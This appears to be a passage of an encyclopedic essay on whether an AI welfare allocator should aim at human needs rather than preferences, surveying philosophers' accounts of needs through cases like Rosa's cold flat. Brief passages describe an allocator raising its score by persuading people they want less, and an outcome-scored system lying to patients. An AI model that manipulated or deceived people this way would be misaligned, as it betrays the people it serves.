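# Human Needs as the Objective of an AI System That Manages Welfare

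## What it means to direct an AI by human needs, and why it is proposed

A needs-based objective directs an AI system to meet human needs, such as food, safety and company, rather than to satisfy human preferences. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably act in line with human values. Most practical work in that field aims to satisfy people's preferences, as inferred from their choices or ratings, and much of the interest in needs comes from writers who think preferences are the wrong target.

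An objective is the standard by which a system ranks its options. In reinforcement learning, a widely used training method, the objective is a number called the reward. The system acts, receives a reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring more reward. For a chess program, the reward can simply be for winning. An allocator is an AI system that decides who gets which resources or services, such as hours of home care or grants from a hardship fund. It has no equally simple measure of success, so someone has to define a good outcome, and any definition will amount to a claim about how well people's lives are going.

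### Welfare, and where needs fit

In philosophy, welfare, or well-being, means how well a person's life goes for that person. There are three standard kinds of theory about what it consists of. Hedonic theories equate it with pleasure and the absence of suffering. Desire theories equate it with getting what one wants, though more careful versions count only what a person would want if well informed, or the wants that person wishes to have. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, autonomy and accomplishment, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth kind, perfectionism, which holds that a good life consists in the excellent exercise of human capacities like courage and practical wisdom.

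The theories often agree, but they differ about someone like an old man who lives on toast, sees nobody, and sincerely says he is content. He may be doing fine on a hedonic theory, and on a desire theory too, since he wants nothing he lacks, but he is doing badly on most objective lists.

Needs are closest to the objective list, because a body needs protein whether or not anyone wants it. Whether the idea of a need can really be separated from what people want is disputed, however. A list of needs is also narrower than an objective list, since it includes only what a person must have to avoid serious harm and leaves out much that makes a life better. A hedonist could also accept a list of needs as a working guide, because hunger hurts, and so could a desire theorist, because nearly everyone wants to eat. A designer can therefore make some progress with needs before choosing a theory of welfare,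 but the case of the man and his toast requires a choice.

### Maslow's five levels, and what an objective has to add

The American psychologist Abraham Maslow published the best-known ordered account of needs in 1943. It starts with physiological needs such as food, water and sleep. Next come safety, which includes health and a secure livelihood as well as freedom from violence; love and belonging; esteem, meaning both the respect of others and self-respect; and finally self-actualization, or becoming all that one is capable of becoming. Maslow offered this as a theory of what motivates people. Using it to decide what people should receive first would need a separate argument, even if the evidence for the order were perfect.

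Five headings don't yet make an objective. Suppose an allocator runs a city's hardship fund, and two of the applicants are Rosa, whose flat is cold, and Tom, who hasn't had a visitor in a month. The designer would have to supply:

- A list. Warmth is surely on it. Is company, or is that only something Tom would like?
- A measure for each item on the list: the temperature of the flat, the number of visits, Tom's own report of how lonely he is.
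- An order, which puts warmth above company or the other way round.
- A priority rule, which turns the order into decisions. Warmth may come first always, or only until the flat reaches some set temperature.
- A rule for sharing between people. An order of needs within one life leaves open whether to heat one very cold flat or five chilly ones. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) describes two classic rules of this kind, a utilitarian one that adds up everybody's welfare with equal weight, and a Rawlsian one (after the philosopher John Rawls) that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.
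- A place for choice. Rosa may prefer to sit in the cold and spend the money on train fares to see her daughter.

The order of needs is easy to confuse with the priority rule, but the same list, measures and order can lead to different choices under different rules. Suppose warmth ranks above company, and the fund can offer Rosa one of two packages, with each need scored from 0 to 1. Package A gives her 0.9 on warmth and 0.2 on company. Package B gives her 0.8 on warmth and 0.9 on company. If any gain in warmth outweighs every gain in company, A wins. If warmth counts as met at 0.75, both packages meet it, and B wins on company. If the designer instead multiplies warmth by 0.7 and company by 0.3 and adds the results, B wins with 0.83 to A's 0.69.

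### The case against preferences

The preference-based approach spares the designer most of this work, which is a large part of its appeal. It draws on data that people produce anyway. It also has a precedent in economics. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) explains that economists have long used preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare. To train a chatbot, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers, then steer the system toward the kind of answer those people favour.

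*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) splits the preference-based approach into four claims and disputes all of them. The first is that people behave roughly as though they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents maximize expected utility, where utility is a number measuring how much an agent prefers an outcome. The third is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that one serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

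Take the first claim. Systems that learn preferences from behaviour commonly assume that the probability of a person making choice *c* follows the formula

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random. With two options worth 1 and 0, and β = 2, the person takes the better one about 88% of the time. The system runs this backwards: it observes the choices and works out which utilities would make them likely.

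But people err systematically rather than at random. Their answers change with the wording of a question, they weigh losses more than equal gains, and they misjudge very small and very large probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't rule out that a person systematically acts *against* their own preferences, even if one favours simple explanations. The formula shows why, since reversing the signs of both β and U leaves its predictions unchanged. Some assumption about how people err therefore has to come from outside the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would solve part of the problem while still using preferences.

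The objection to utility functions that bears most on needs is that they represent preferences with a single number, which assumes that a person can always rank two options or call them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. The two options are good and bad in such different ways that there may be no fact about which the person prefers. Li reports related evidence from two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl, in which about half the participants chose in ways that don't fit standard models of rational preference.

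A ranked list of needs that put material security first would settle the emigrant's problem in favour of security. But if the two goods have no common scale, that answer would be a choice made on the emigrant's behalf rather than a discovery. The same paper models a human decision in three steps: evaluate the options by each value separately, "commensurate" the results into a ranking where possible, then decide. The procedures it mentions for the middle step include giving one value strict priority over the rest, and keeping some values within set limits while maximizing others. In this model, a list of needs supplies the separate evaluations and the priority rule commensurates them, so giving up preferences doesn't remove the middle step.

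Preferences also leave out reasons. A preference records only that someone favours one thing over another, and without the reason a system has little to guide it when the options are new. If Tom turns down a place at a lunch club, he may dislike the food, dread strangers or have no way of getting there, and each case calls for a different kind of help.

Preferences can also change, and the system that serves them can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. An allocator scored on satisfied preferences could raise its score by finding Tom a visitor or by persuading him that he never wanted one. Needs look much harder to manipulate, at least at the bottom of the hierarchy, because persuasion can't lower the number of calories a person has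 to eat. This is less obvious for esteem, since what a person needs to feel respected plausibly depends on what others have led them to expect.

All this favours needs less than it might seem to. Instead of needs, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with the standards proper to its social role, as negotiated by the people it affects. For an allocator, those might be the standards of a good welfare officer, and the people concerned might well agree that urgent need comes first. But the priority would then rest on their agreement, and a different public could agree on something else. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which still describes the preference-based approach as dominant, quotes Arvan's more radical claim that reliably aligning language models with human values is provably impossible. If that is right, switching to needs would hardly avoid the problem,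 since needs-based systems would have to be reliable too.

### Gabriel's comparison of targets

The closest thing to a direct argument for needs is in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020). Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, considers six things an AI system could align with, mostly in the simple case of one person and one system. Each addresses a problem with the one before it.

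| Target | What the system does | The trouble with it, according to Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People choose badly, and adapt to deprivation |
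| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Full information is compatible with harmful ends |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | It doesn't settle conflicts between people, or whose interests count |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone has to choose the values |

Needs appear in the fifth row, but the key step in the argument is the third, where Gabriel finds three faults with revealed preferences. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They also have preferences about how *others* should live, some of them malicious. And their preferences adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how people with little opportunity and little hope reconcile themselves to deprivation. An allocator that goes by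 requests will give the least to people who have learned to ask for the least, which seems close to disqualifying for a system that manages welfare.

The second fault can involve very many people. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites UNICEF's estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide suffer violent "discipline" in a given month, and that roughly 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A system that adds up adults' preferences includes that belief, whereas starting from the child's need for safety gives a reason to leave it out.

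Moving to informed preferences fixes mistakes that come from ignorance, but it doesn't help when informed people want to hurt themselves or somebody else. Gabriel also considers richer ideas of rationality, under which devoting one's life to counting blades of grass is irrational, but he finds too little agreement about what such rationality requires. He finds more agreement about interests. People disagree about what well-being is, he argues, but within a fairly narrow range, and most accounts include health and security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. This list includes most of Maslow's needs and adds a couple, but doesn't rank them.

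Even so, Gabriel treats human interests as a boundary that AI systems should not cross rather than as their complete target. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that does not entitle them to steal, and making a scapegoat of an innocent person may serve the interests of a whole society. He says an account based on interests or needs has no way to trade off one person's claims against another's. It also lacks a principle for deciding whose needs count, including whether those of future people or animals do, and may miss things that are valuable apart from anyone's needs, such as the natural environment. He prefers moral principles that people choose by a fair process, and these could include priority for the worst-off.

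He notes that reinforcement learning maximizes, so it fits most easily with moral theories that also maximize, like utilitarianism. It's less clear how to train a system on the idea that people should have *enough* of certain goods. This difficulty applies to a needs-based objective with thresholds, meaning levels at which a need counts as met.

### What has been proposed

The most explicit call for AI to serve needs is *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, a short editorial by Watkins and Human (2022). They point out that someone who says "I need coffee" implies that coffee is necessary and tea won't do, and that politicians and advertisers use the word "need" in much the same way to rule out alternatives. Whoever defines needs therefore has power over who gets what. An AI system that determines and ranks a patient's needs has considerably more of this power than one that offers the patient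 options for care. Watkins and Human want developers to move from chasing wants to serving needs, and they think well-defined, measurable needs could help systems evaluate their own performance. They favour defining needs as gaps between desired accomplishments and current achievements, for individuals, organizations and societies alike, so their definition still depends on desires. The editorial gives a reason to look for an objective but doesn't provide one. It doesn't rank needs, and it leaves open how to measure them, how to prioritize among them and how to tell when one has been satisfied.

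In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) derive five values from what humanity must have in order to exist: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They argue by reductio that if people chose the opposite of any of these, humans would die out and nobody would be left to value anything. They put survival before flourishing, but describe the five values as a network in which each depends on the others.

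These are requirements of groups, which is a problem for an allocator. Hou and Green acknowledge that people may die in war to protect others and that not everybody has to have children. A population can survive, teach its young and pursue the truth while many of its members go hungry, so a system could honour all five values whether or not it helped Rosa or Tom. The reductio also seems to show only that humanity must have *some* of each value, without establishing how much, which an allocator needs. Hou and Green accept that the values are too abstract to use directly in training, and call for intermediate principles and then concrete rules to connect them with practice.

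In a 2026 paper, Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at AI companies, argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that actively support human flourishing. They raise the familiar objection to preferences that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding. They don't choose between theories of welfare or rank the dimensions of flourishing, and they give grounds for doubting that a fixed ranking could work. They argue that these dimensions trade off differently across cultures, social positions and stages of life, and that what helps a person under scarcity may not help under abundance. They come closest to needs when they discuss measurement. There they suggest tracking a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness (the basic needs in a psychological theory called self-determination theory)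 as early signs of how that person will fare later. To guard against paternalism, they would have users and communities choose the goals themselves. They propose a research programme and don't claim to have a full solution.

Kazeev and Phan propose a much stricter approach, with a minimum standard that no local preference may override. They present it as drawn from what people aspire to on reflection, as opposed to what they reward in the moment. Under this standard, an AI system maximizes competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not trade these away for any gain in competence, and it can refuse if no permitted answer exists. They make honesty a constraint because a system scored only on outcomes has an incentive to lie when lying improves them. For example, a patient who hears an inflated account of a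 treatment is more likely to stick with it. An allocator scored on needs met would have the same incentive.

This proposal has the most usable structure of them all, but it ranks the system's conduct and contains no list of human needs. It leaves contested goals, such as whether to judge educational advice by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, to the people concerned, and for an allocator, contested goals are most of the problem. One could try to add needs to the floor, but an item belongs there only if it is judged against some external benchmark rather than by what a population happens to prefer. Nutrition would probably qualify, but belonging and esteem might not, and they make up a good part of what separates Maslow's hierarchy from a list of physical necessities.

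A limited search found no published specification of an AI objective based on Maslow's hierarchy that supplies all six parts. The closest is *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023), which contrasts Maslow's view with the model of people as rational agents whose behaviour reveals their preferences. On Maslow's view, as Lehman presents it, people's needs don't reduce to a common measure, some needs tend to arise only once lower ones have been met, and people can be confused about how to meet them. The paper puts the five levels into a toy simulation, "Maslow's gridworld", and suggests that machine learning that helped users with their unmet needs might help them to grow. This gives a designer a list of needs, an order and a reason to distrust revealed preferences, but not enough to decide how to divide a hardship fund.

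### Human needs and the needs of machines

A fair amount of the AI research that cites Maslow is about giving an artificial agent needs of its own, rather than directing it by human needs. The survey *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023) arranges a robot's motives in a hierarchy, with safety at the bottom, followed by basic, capability and teaming needs, and learning at the top. The robot attends to each level only after satisfying the ones below. *On the Emergence of Symmetrical Reality* (2024) lists Maslow's five levels for humans beside three levels for AI agents. *Humanoid Artificial Consciousness Designed with Large Language Model Based on Psychoanalysis* (2025) gives each of sixteen simulated characters its own ranking of the five needs, to make them behave more like people with different personalities.

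Morgan Waser's *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System* makes the clearest safety case for directing an AI by human needs. Waser matches Maslow's needs to underlying drives for self-preservation, resource collection, community, self-improvement and rationality. Other writers had argued that a purely rational machine would pursue resources like a sociopath. Waser answers that a machine with a drive for community would have reason to follow the rules, because betraying a community means losing the large advantages of belonging to it. This seems to hold only while the machine gains more from people than it could get without them, and a very capable machine might not.

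That proposal is about the machine's own motives, and even if it failed completely, the case for a needs-based objective would be unaffected. An allocator can rank Rosa's warmth above Tom's company, or the reverse, without having any needs itself. The two ideas can also conflict, because a robot that puts its own safety first, as in the survey's hierarchy, will sometimes have a reason to put a person's needs second.

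## What counts as a need

A designer who wants a list of needs must have some way to decide which of the many things people say they need belong on it. In 1965 the political philosopher Brian Barry argued that the idea of a need can't settle this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, his objection is that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y". If someone says that Mary needs a hat, nobody can tell how much the hat matters without knowing what it is for, perhaps to avoid sunburn. Terrorists need bomb-making equipment, after all, and a Ferrari may need new leather seats. For Barry, all the importance of a need comes from Y, and so "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends".

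If Barry is right, "Rosa needs a heater" only means that a heater is necessary for something, such as keeping her flat at 18 degrees, and the designer still has to say why that matters. A needs-based objective would then be a list of ends the designer chose on other grounds. Barry accepted that in core cases the context narrows the end to something like health, but he didn't think this gave needs any standing of their own.

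### Whether avoiding harm is just another end

The philosophers David Wiggins and Garrett Thomson reply that Barry conflates two kinds of need. An instrumental need is something required for an end that a person may or may not have. An arsonist needs a match, but that gives nobody a reason to provide one. A categorical need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whatever their aims. If someone says that a baby needs its nappy changed, it would be bizarre to ask "what for?". According to Wiggins, avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means in this categorical sense, so it doesn't have to be supplied as a further end. Thomson argues much the same, but calls instrumental needs "derivative" and categorical needs "basic".

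This is partly a claim about language, and as such it is doubtful. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, argues that "need" has a single meaning and works like "must". He borrows the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "must", which Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of ‘Need’*, gives in a more formal version. Slightly simplified, it is:

$$\text{need}(P)\ \text{is true} \iff P\ \text{holds in every situation in}\ \mathrm{Best}(f, g)$$

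Here *f* is the set of facts the speaker takes as given, and *g* is some standard or ideal. Best(*f*, *g*) contains the possible situations that fit those facts and come closest to meeting that standard. So "Rosa needs a heater" is true, by the standard of her health, if she has a heater in every situation that fits those facts and in which she stays well.

The word "need" places no limit on *g*. Fletcher's example is "Hillary needs water", which could mean that she is badly dehydrated, that a dystopian government makes citizens carry water, or that someone should water her prize plants. This is a problem for Wiggins, because the context, rather than the word, would supply the reference to harm.

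Under the formula, what a person needs also depends on which facts are held fixed. If Rosa could move in with her daughter, she could stay well without a heater, so she wouldn't need one. Anyone who rules out that move as unacceptable is therefore deciding part of what she needs.

Shaw defends a version of Wiggins's view by distinguishing needing something from *having a need* for it. A king who has ordered a prisoner's death can truly say that the prisoner needs to die, given the decree, but it would be odd to say that the prisoner has a need to die. Shaw concludes that saying someone has a need invokes a standard centred on that person, normally the person's welfare. Welfare is only the default standard, since an addict in withdrawal can have a need for heroin even though it is bad for him. Plants also have a need for water in this sense, so explaining why Rosa's needs give others a reason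 to act requires a further premise about moral status.

McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, takes no position on what "need" means and defends biological needs that hold independently of anyone's purposes, arguing in part that they are objective. This seems the better approach for an allocator, because a designer can stipulate that "need" will mean categorical need, and English usage can't make that stipulation right or wrong.

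The designer can't stipulate what counts as harm as easily, so a weaker form of Barry's objection survives. Whether a month without visitors has harmed Tom depends on which theory of welfare one accepts, as it did with the old man and his toast. The reply to Barry does fix one end for everybody, so the allocator doesn't have to investigate each applicant's aims, and it keeps the leather seats off the list. But much of the dispute about welfare becomes a dispute about what counts as harm.

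One attempt to define harm more fully appeals to the interests underlying a person's desires. Metapsychology's review of *The Philosophy of Need*, a collection of essays, describes a view on which desires are contingent and malleable but express basic interests, and fundamental needs rest on interests a person can't escape. This would explain how Tom could turn down a lunch club and still need company. But someone would have to identify the underlying interest, and Tom might well disagree with their conclusion.

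### Harm compared with what?

Fletcher raises a more technical difficulty that matters a good deal for allocation. In his example, Felipe is flourishing when he contracts an illness. Without a transplant he will have far less enjoyment, moderate pain for long periods and less ability to pursue his goals, but he will survive and still be able to run his own life. If people need only what keeps them above some fixed minimum, Felipe doesn't need the transplant, which seems wrong.

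Fletcher therefore considers measuring harm as a fall from a person's current level of well-being. He doubts there is a good way to say how big a fall must be to count as "serious", and finds it more plausible that people need whatever they must have to avoid any harm. On that view, someone with a headache needs painkillers.

Measuring from a person's current level of well-being has a drawback for people who have been badly off for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that well-being runs from 0 to 100, the fixed minimum is 30, and a fall of 25 points counts as serious.

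| Person | Now | Without help | With help | Need, by the fixed minimum? | Need, if only serious falls count? | Need, if any fall counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felipe, who is ill | 90 | 50 | 90 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rosa, whose flat has been cold for years | 25 | 25 | 35 | Yes | No | No |
| Someone with a headache coming on | 80 | 79 | 80 | No | No | Yes |

Rosa does badly in the last two columns because staying cold wouldn't make her worse off than she is now. An allocator that worked this way would give the least to people who are used to having the least, the same fault Gabriel found in revealed preferences. Comparing Rosa with how she would be if she had the heater would avoid this, but it would also count anything that improves a person's life as a need, leaving no distinction between needs and other benefits.

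A designer could use both tests and count something as a need if it either lifts a person above the minimum or prevents a serious fall. That seems sensible, but the designer would have to choose where to set the minimum and how large a fall counts as serious, because the concept of a need doesn't determine either number.

### Which needs carry weight

In 1984 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what would make a need matter more than a desire. What he calls a free volitional need exists only because of a desire that the person could give up, such as a hobby painter's need for brushes. A constrained volitional need depends on a desire that the person can't get rid of, such as an addiction. A non-volitional need doesn't depend on desire at all, like a sick person's need for medicine. Frankfurt argues that going without harms a person only if the need is constrained or non-volitional, and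 that only these two kinds have the special moral force people associate with the word "need".

This filter is useful to an allocator, though an addict's need for heroin passes it. An allocator that used no other test would have a reason to supply the drug. But something else might relieve the withdrawal, and Wiggins's account allows for this.

Wiggins grades needs in several ways:

- Badness is how grave the harm would be if the need went unmet.
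- Urgency is how soon someone has to act to prevent the harm.
- Entrenchment is how far the need resists change. A person's need for a car may go away if the bus route improves, but no change of circumstances will remove the need for water.
- Substitutability is whether something else would do instead.

He separately calls a need *basic* if it results from a law of nature, an unchangeable fact about the environment, or the human constitution. The needs that matter morally are those he calls *vital*. A need is vital if leaving it unmet would cause serious harm, the need is entrenched, and hardly anything else could replace the thing needed.

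Rosa's need for warmth looks vital by these tests, at least in January. Her need for an electric heater doesn't, because insulation or a repaired boiler might do as well. Similarly, an addict may have a vital need for relief but not for heroin. Tom's isolation is harder to classify. It is less urgent than Rosa's cold, since another week alone probably won't do him much damage, but over several years it could be just as bad. Badness and urgency can therefore rank the same two people differently, and Wiggins's definition of a vital need gives no rule for which should take priority.

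Thomson also separates dispositional needs from occurrent ones. Everyone has a dispositional need for sleep, but only someone who has gone without sleep has an occurrent need for it, and only an occurrent need gives others a reason to offer a bed. A list of needs describes dispositional ones, so an allocator has to find out who is going without before it can use the list to make decisions.

### Three ways of drawing up the list

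Frankfurt and Wiggins provide tests. Other philosophers have gone further and drawn up lists, each starting from some idea of what needs are for.

David Braybrooke starts from social roles. On his account, published in 1987, something is a basic need if people couldn't carry out the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker without it. The aim is that everyone should have a genuine choice of taking up these roles. His list contains:

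- a life-supporting relation to the environment
- whatever the body requires to stay intact, including food, water, exercise and rest
- companionship
- education
- social acceptance and recognition
- sexual activity
- recreation
- freedom from harassment, which includes not being continually frightened

Braybrooke defines course-of-life needs as those that people in a society typically have whatever their projects. He contrasts them with adventitious needs, which come with a project, like a climber's need for rope.

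Len Doyal and Ian Gough (1991) derive only two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, from what people must have to take part in *any* form of life without impairment. By autonomy they mean the mental competence to deliberate and choose. They then use social science to find the "intermediate needs" that contribute to these two: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe work, a safe physical environment, health care, security in childhood, significant primary relationships, physical security, economic security, education, safe birth control and safe child-bearing. They also suggest indicators for checking whether people have these things.

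In David Miller's work from 1999 onwards, a person suffers harm when they can't live a minimally decent life in their society, whose norms help to define what is decent. He distinguishes basic needs, the conditions for a decent life anywhere, from societal needs, the larger set of conditions for a decent life in a particular society. Food is a basic need, and literacy is a societal need in any technologically advanced society.

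Both Braybrooke's list and Doyal and Gough's include food, health, safety and close relationships, so Tom's case for company is better than it first looked. They differ on what Maslow calls esteem. Braybrooke includes social acceptance and recognition, whereas Doyal and Gough have no separate item for esteem and would presumably count it only so far as it supports health or autonomy. Only Braybrooke's list includes sexual activity. Neither list has a close equivalent of self-actualization. A designer who treats all five of Maslow's levels as needs therefore goes beyond two of the best-developed philosophical accounts, and will have to find support for the top of the hierarchy elsewhere.

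Internet access shows the disagreement more sharply. Suppose Tom has no connection at home, and asks the hardship fund to pay for one. These are the answers the five accounts seem to give:

| Account | What decides the matter | Does Tom need a connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether the need rests on a desire Tom could give up | Yes if he must order medicine online, no if he wants to watch films |
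| Wiggins | Badness, entrenchment, substitutability | Probably not while a telephone and a public counter would do |
| Braybrooke | Whether he could fill the four roles without it | Yes if people now find work and deal with the authorities mainly online |
| Doyal and Gough | Whether any form of life requires it | No, but it may be his means of meeting a need for relationships or economic security |
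| Miller | Whether a decent life in his society requires it | Probably yes in a highly connected city, as a societal need |

Under Doyal and Gough's account, Tom would get the internet connection because of what it does for him, and a weekly visitor might do the same thing better. Under Miller's account, if a decent life in Tom's city includes being able to get online, he needs that ability even if he has a visitor. An allocator that followed Miller would therefore have to fund some things that an allocator following Doyal and Gough could replace with cheaper ones.

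Several of the answers in the table also depend on what the city does. If it closes its public counters and moves every form online, Tom will need something he could previously do without. Institutions create and remove societal needs like this all the time, and an allocator that only accepted online applications would create some of the need it was meant to meet. Needs looked safer than preferences because a system can't persuade people to stop needing calories, but that reasoning doesn't apply to societal needs.

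### Needs and satisfiers

Examples like this invite the broader objection that no single list of needs can hold for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the hypothetical example of members of a Bedouin tribe who say they need camels, pita bread, swords and good copies of the Koran, and young New Yorkers who say they need the internet and reliable mass transit. Even within one society, some people can't imagine life without music or long walks, while others see no point in either. Things also move onto the list over time, as people once regarded refrigerators, television sets and central heating as mere wants. This raises the suspicion that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy.

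The usual reply is that general needs stay the same, while the particular things or activities that meet them, called satisfiers, vary. Everyone needs protection from threats to health, but sensible precautions differ between Inuit and people who live where mosquitoes spread disease. Everyone may need recreation, which one person gets from listening to music and another only from walking in the mountains.

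This works well for health, where there is usually independent evidence about which satisfiers meet the need. A doctor can find out, for example, whether bed nets reduce malaria. It is less convincing for swords. They might satisfy a need for safety or recognition, or the tribe might just like having them, and the answer depends on how one describes the need. If the description is vague enough, almost anything people want can count as a local satisfier of a universal need. A list of needs can therefore be universal because it is right about human beings, or only because its headings are broad enough to cover anything.

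Broad headings also leave most of an allocator's decisions open. The heading "recreation", for example, doesn't determine whether it should pay for a concert ticket or a pair of boots. A more specific list is more useful but less universal.

Miller accepts that some needs vary between societies but denies that this makes them less objective. It can be a fact that someone who can't read is unable to live decently in Stockholm, even if they could have done so in a medieval village. This seems right, but norms of decency can be bad. If a society thinks it indecent for a woman to travel alone, Miller's account appears to give her a societal need for an escort. A designer would then have to decide whether the allocator should provide escorts or treat the norm as the problem.

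Some evidence about culture comes from psychology. *Need Satisfaction and Well-Being* studied college students in the United States, Australia, Mexico, Venezuela, the Philippines, Malaysia, China and Japan. The students rated how far they satisfied various needs in their different roles and reported their well-being. Asian participants gave lower average ratings for autonomy, competence and self-actualization, but perceived need satisfaction still predicted overall well-being.

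This evidence counts against the strongest version of the objection, that needs like autonomy are simply a Western preoccupation. But it is limited, because the participants were all students and supplied both sets of ratings themselves. A correlation between feeling competent and feeling well also doesn't show that people who lack competence come to serious harm, as they would have to for competence to be a categorical need. Gough (2023) continues to defend universality and aims to develop a theory of value based on universal human needs as an alternative to preference satisfaction.

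### Whether welfare consists in meeting needs

Rosa could have a warm flat, enough to eat and good health care, and her life could still be going badly. Doyal and Gough describe needs as preconditions of taking part in life, and Braybrooke describes them as what people require to fill roles, so on both accounts someone can have every need met and do nothing worthwhile. If needs are only conditions of welfare, an allocator that meets them all has given people a good starting position, but not necessarily a good life. It would have nothing further to aim at only if welfare *consisted* in met needs.

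Few philosophers argue that welfare consists in met needs. Fardell (2022) does, in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, but the needs Fardell means are quite unlike those on the lists above.

Fardell says that something is a categorical need if it meets three conditions. The person needs it for its own sake, whatever other purposes it serves. Whether the person needs it is a fact that doesn't depend on what they currently think. And the person can't decide to stop needing it. Most philosophers also assume that categorical needs are minimal, that everyone shares them (or at least everyone in a given society), and that other people have a duty to help meet them. Fardell argues that these additional features belong to one type of categorical need, the type suited to questions about what people owe each other.

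Fardell calls the other type personal needs. They come from a person's commitments, such as a vocation, a friendship, a cause or a religious tradition. For someone who gardens to relax, gardening is a hobby, and something equally pleasant could replace it. Someone else may find that they have to garden and that nothing else will do. That person has a commitment, and whatever it requires of them is a personal need.

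The obvious objection is that people choose their projects and can drop them. Miller once held that needs could come from a person's life plan, but later gave up this view, partly because plans are too easy to change. Fardell agrees that this defeats Miller's early view, but denies that all personal ends are voluntary. People often face demands that they never chose, or that they chose long ago and can't now shake off. The evidence is how these demands feel, as when someone feels that they must help a friend even though morality doesn't require it.

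Fardell accepts that such evidence isn't very firm. People can fail to feel a commitment they have, or feel bound by one they don't have. An allocator would be in an even worse position to judge, since it would have to assess a person's commitments from outside.

The theory is mainly about the structure of well-being. Fardell claims that meeting one personal need cannot make up for failing to meet another, and that no quantity of pure pleasure can take priority over a commitment, because the pleasure is merely attractive while the commitment is binding. This contradicts the assumption, made by economists and many philosophers, that well-being can be measured on a single scale, so that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. According to Fardell, these limits on compensation seriously challenge any ethical or political theory that relies on adding up well-being within one person's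 life.

Risk is a well-known difficulty for views on which no amount of trivial goods could outweigh a life. People will accept a tiny chance of death for quite trivial goods, and this seems reasonable. Fardell takes the objection seriously and postpones a full answer, but suggests that people justifiably take such risks because, over a whole life, they are risking some needs for the sake of others.

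On Fardell's view, Rosa's visits to her daughter may be a personal need. In that case, if she sits in the cold to pay for the train fares, she is choosing between two needs she can't both meet, rather than putting a want ahead of a need. Personal need is also the closest idea in the philosophical literature considered here to Maslow's self-actualization, because Fardell means a person's own calling, which may demand a great deal and which others don't have to share.

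But personal needs concern how it is best for a particular person to live, and Fardell says they won't normally be an appropriate standard for public purposes. It would be obviously unfair to give people more because their callings happen to be expensive, so that a sculptor in bronze got far more than a poet.

### Whether needs add anything to harm

Fletcher criticizes Gillian Brock and Soran Reader's argument that need is a fundamental moral concept that cannot be reduced to values, rules or virtues. Fletcher calls this view ambitious needs theory and poses a dilemma for it. The important claims about needs are either about what morality requires or about what is necessary for a person's own good.

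On the first option, needs can't explain moral requirements, because they are moral requirements under another name. Fletcher compares this to claiming that etiquette is the foundation of morality while using "etiquette" to mean what everyone else means by "morality". The option also wrongly implies that an unconscious, badly dehydrated person doesn't need water when nobody can reach them, because nobody then has a duty to bring it.

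On the second option, Fletcher thinks the most plausible reading is that people need what they must have to avoid harm. In that case, the moral importance comes from harm, and the concept of need is dispensable. He concludes that "We don't need needs-talk". He does not object to the more modest view that some needs matter more than others.

This should worry a philosopher who wants to rebuild ethics around needs more than it worries a designer. Even if harm is what ultimately matters, a list of needs could be a good summary of the main ways people come to harm, much as a list of vital signs is useful to a nurse who cares about health. But when Rosa's warmth competes with Tom's company, the designer has to compare the harms, because it isn't enough to say that warmth is a need. On Fletcher's account, both are needs if both people will suffer without them, and so is a painkiller for a headache.

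Fardell's personal needs do not reduce to harm, because they depend on commitments, but they carry no automatic claim on anyone else. Only the needs that reduce to harm seem to have a good claim on a public fund, which seems to have no general duty to meet the needs that make up a good life. Given these arguments, it seems unlikely that a needs-based objective could use one list both to decide which needs a public fund should meet and to describe a good life.

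### Decisions that come before the list

Putting a list of needs into an objective therefore requires several choices, and the theories help more with some than with others.

- What counts as harm, and compared with what. The designer needs at least a working view of welfare here, because the case of the contented man with no visitors won't go away. A fixed minimum protects Rosa, and a test based on serious falls protects Felipe.
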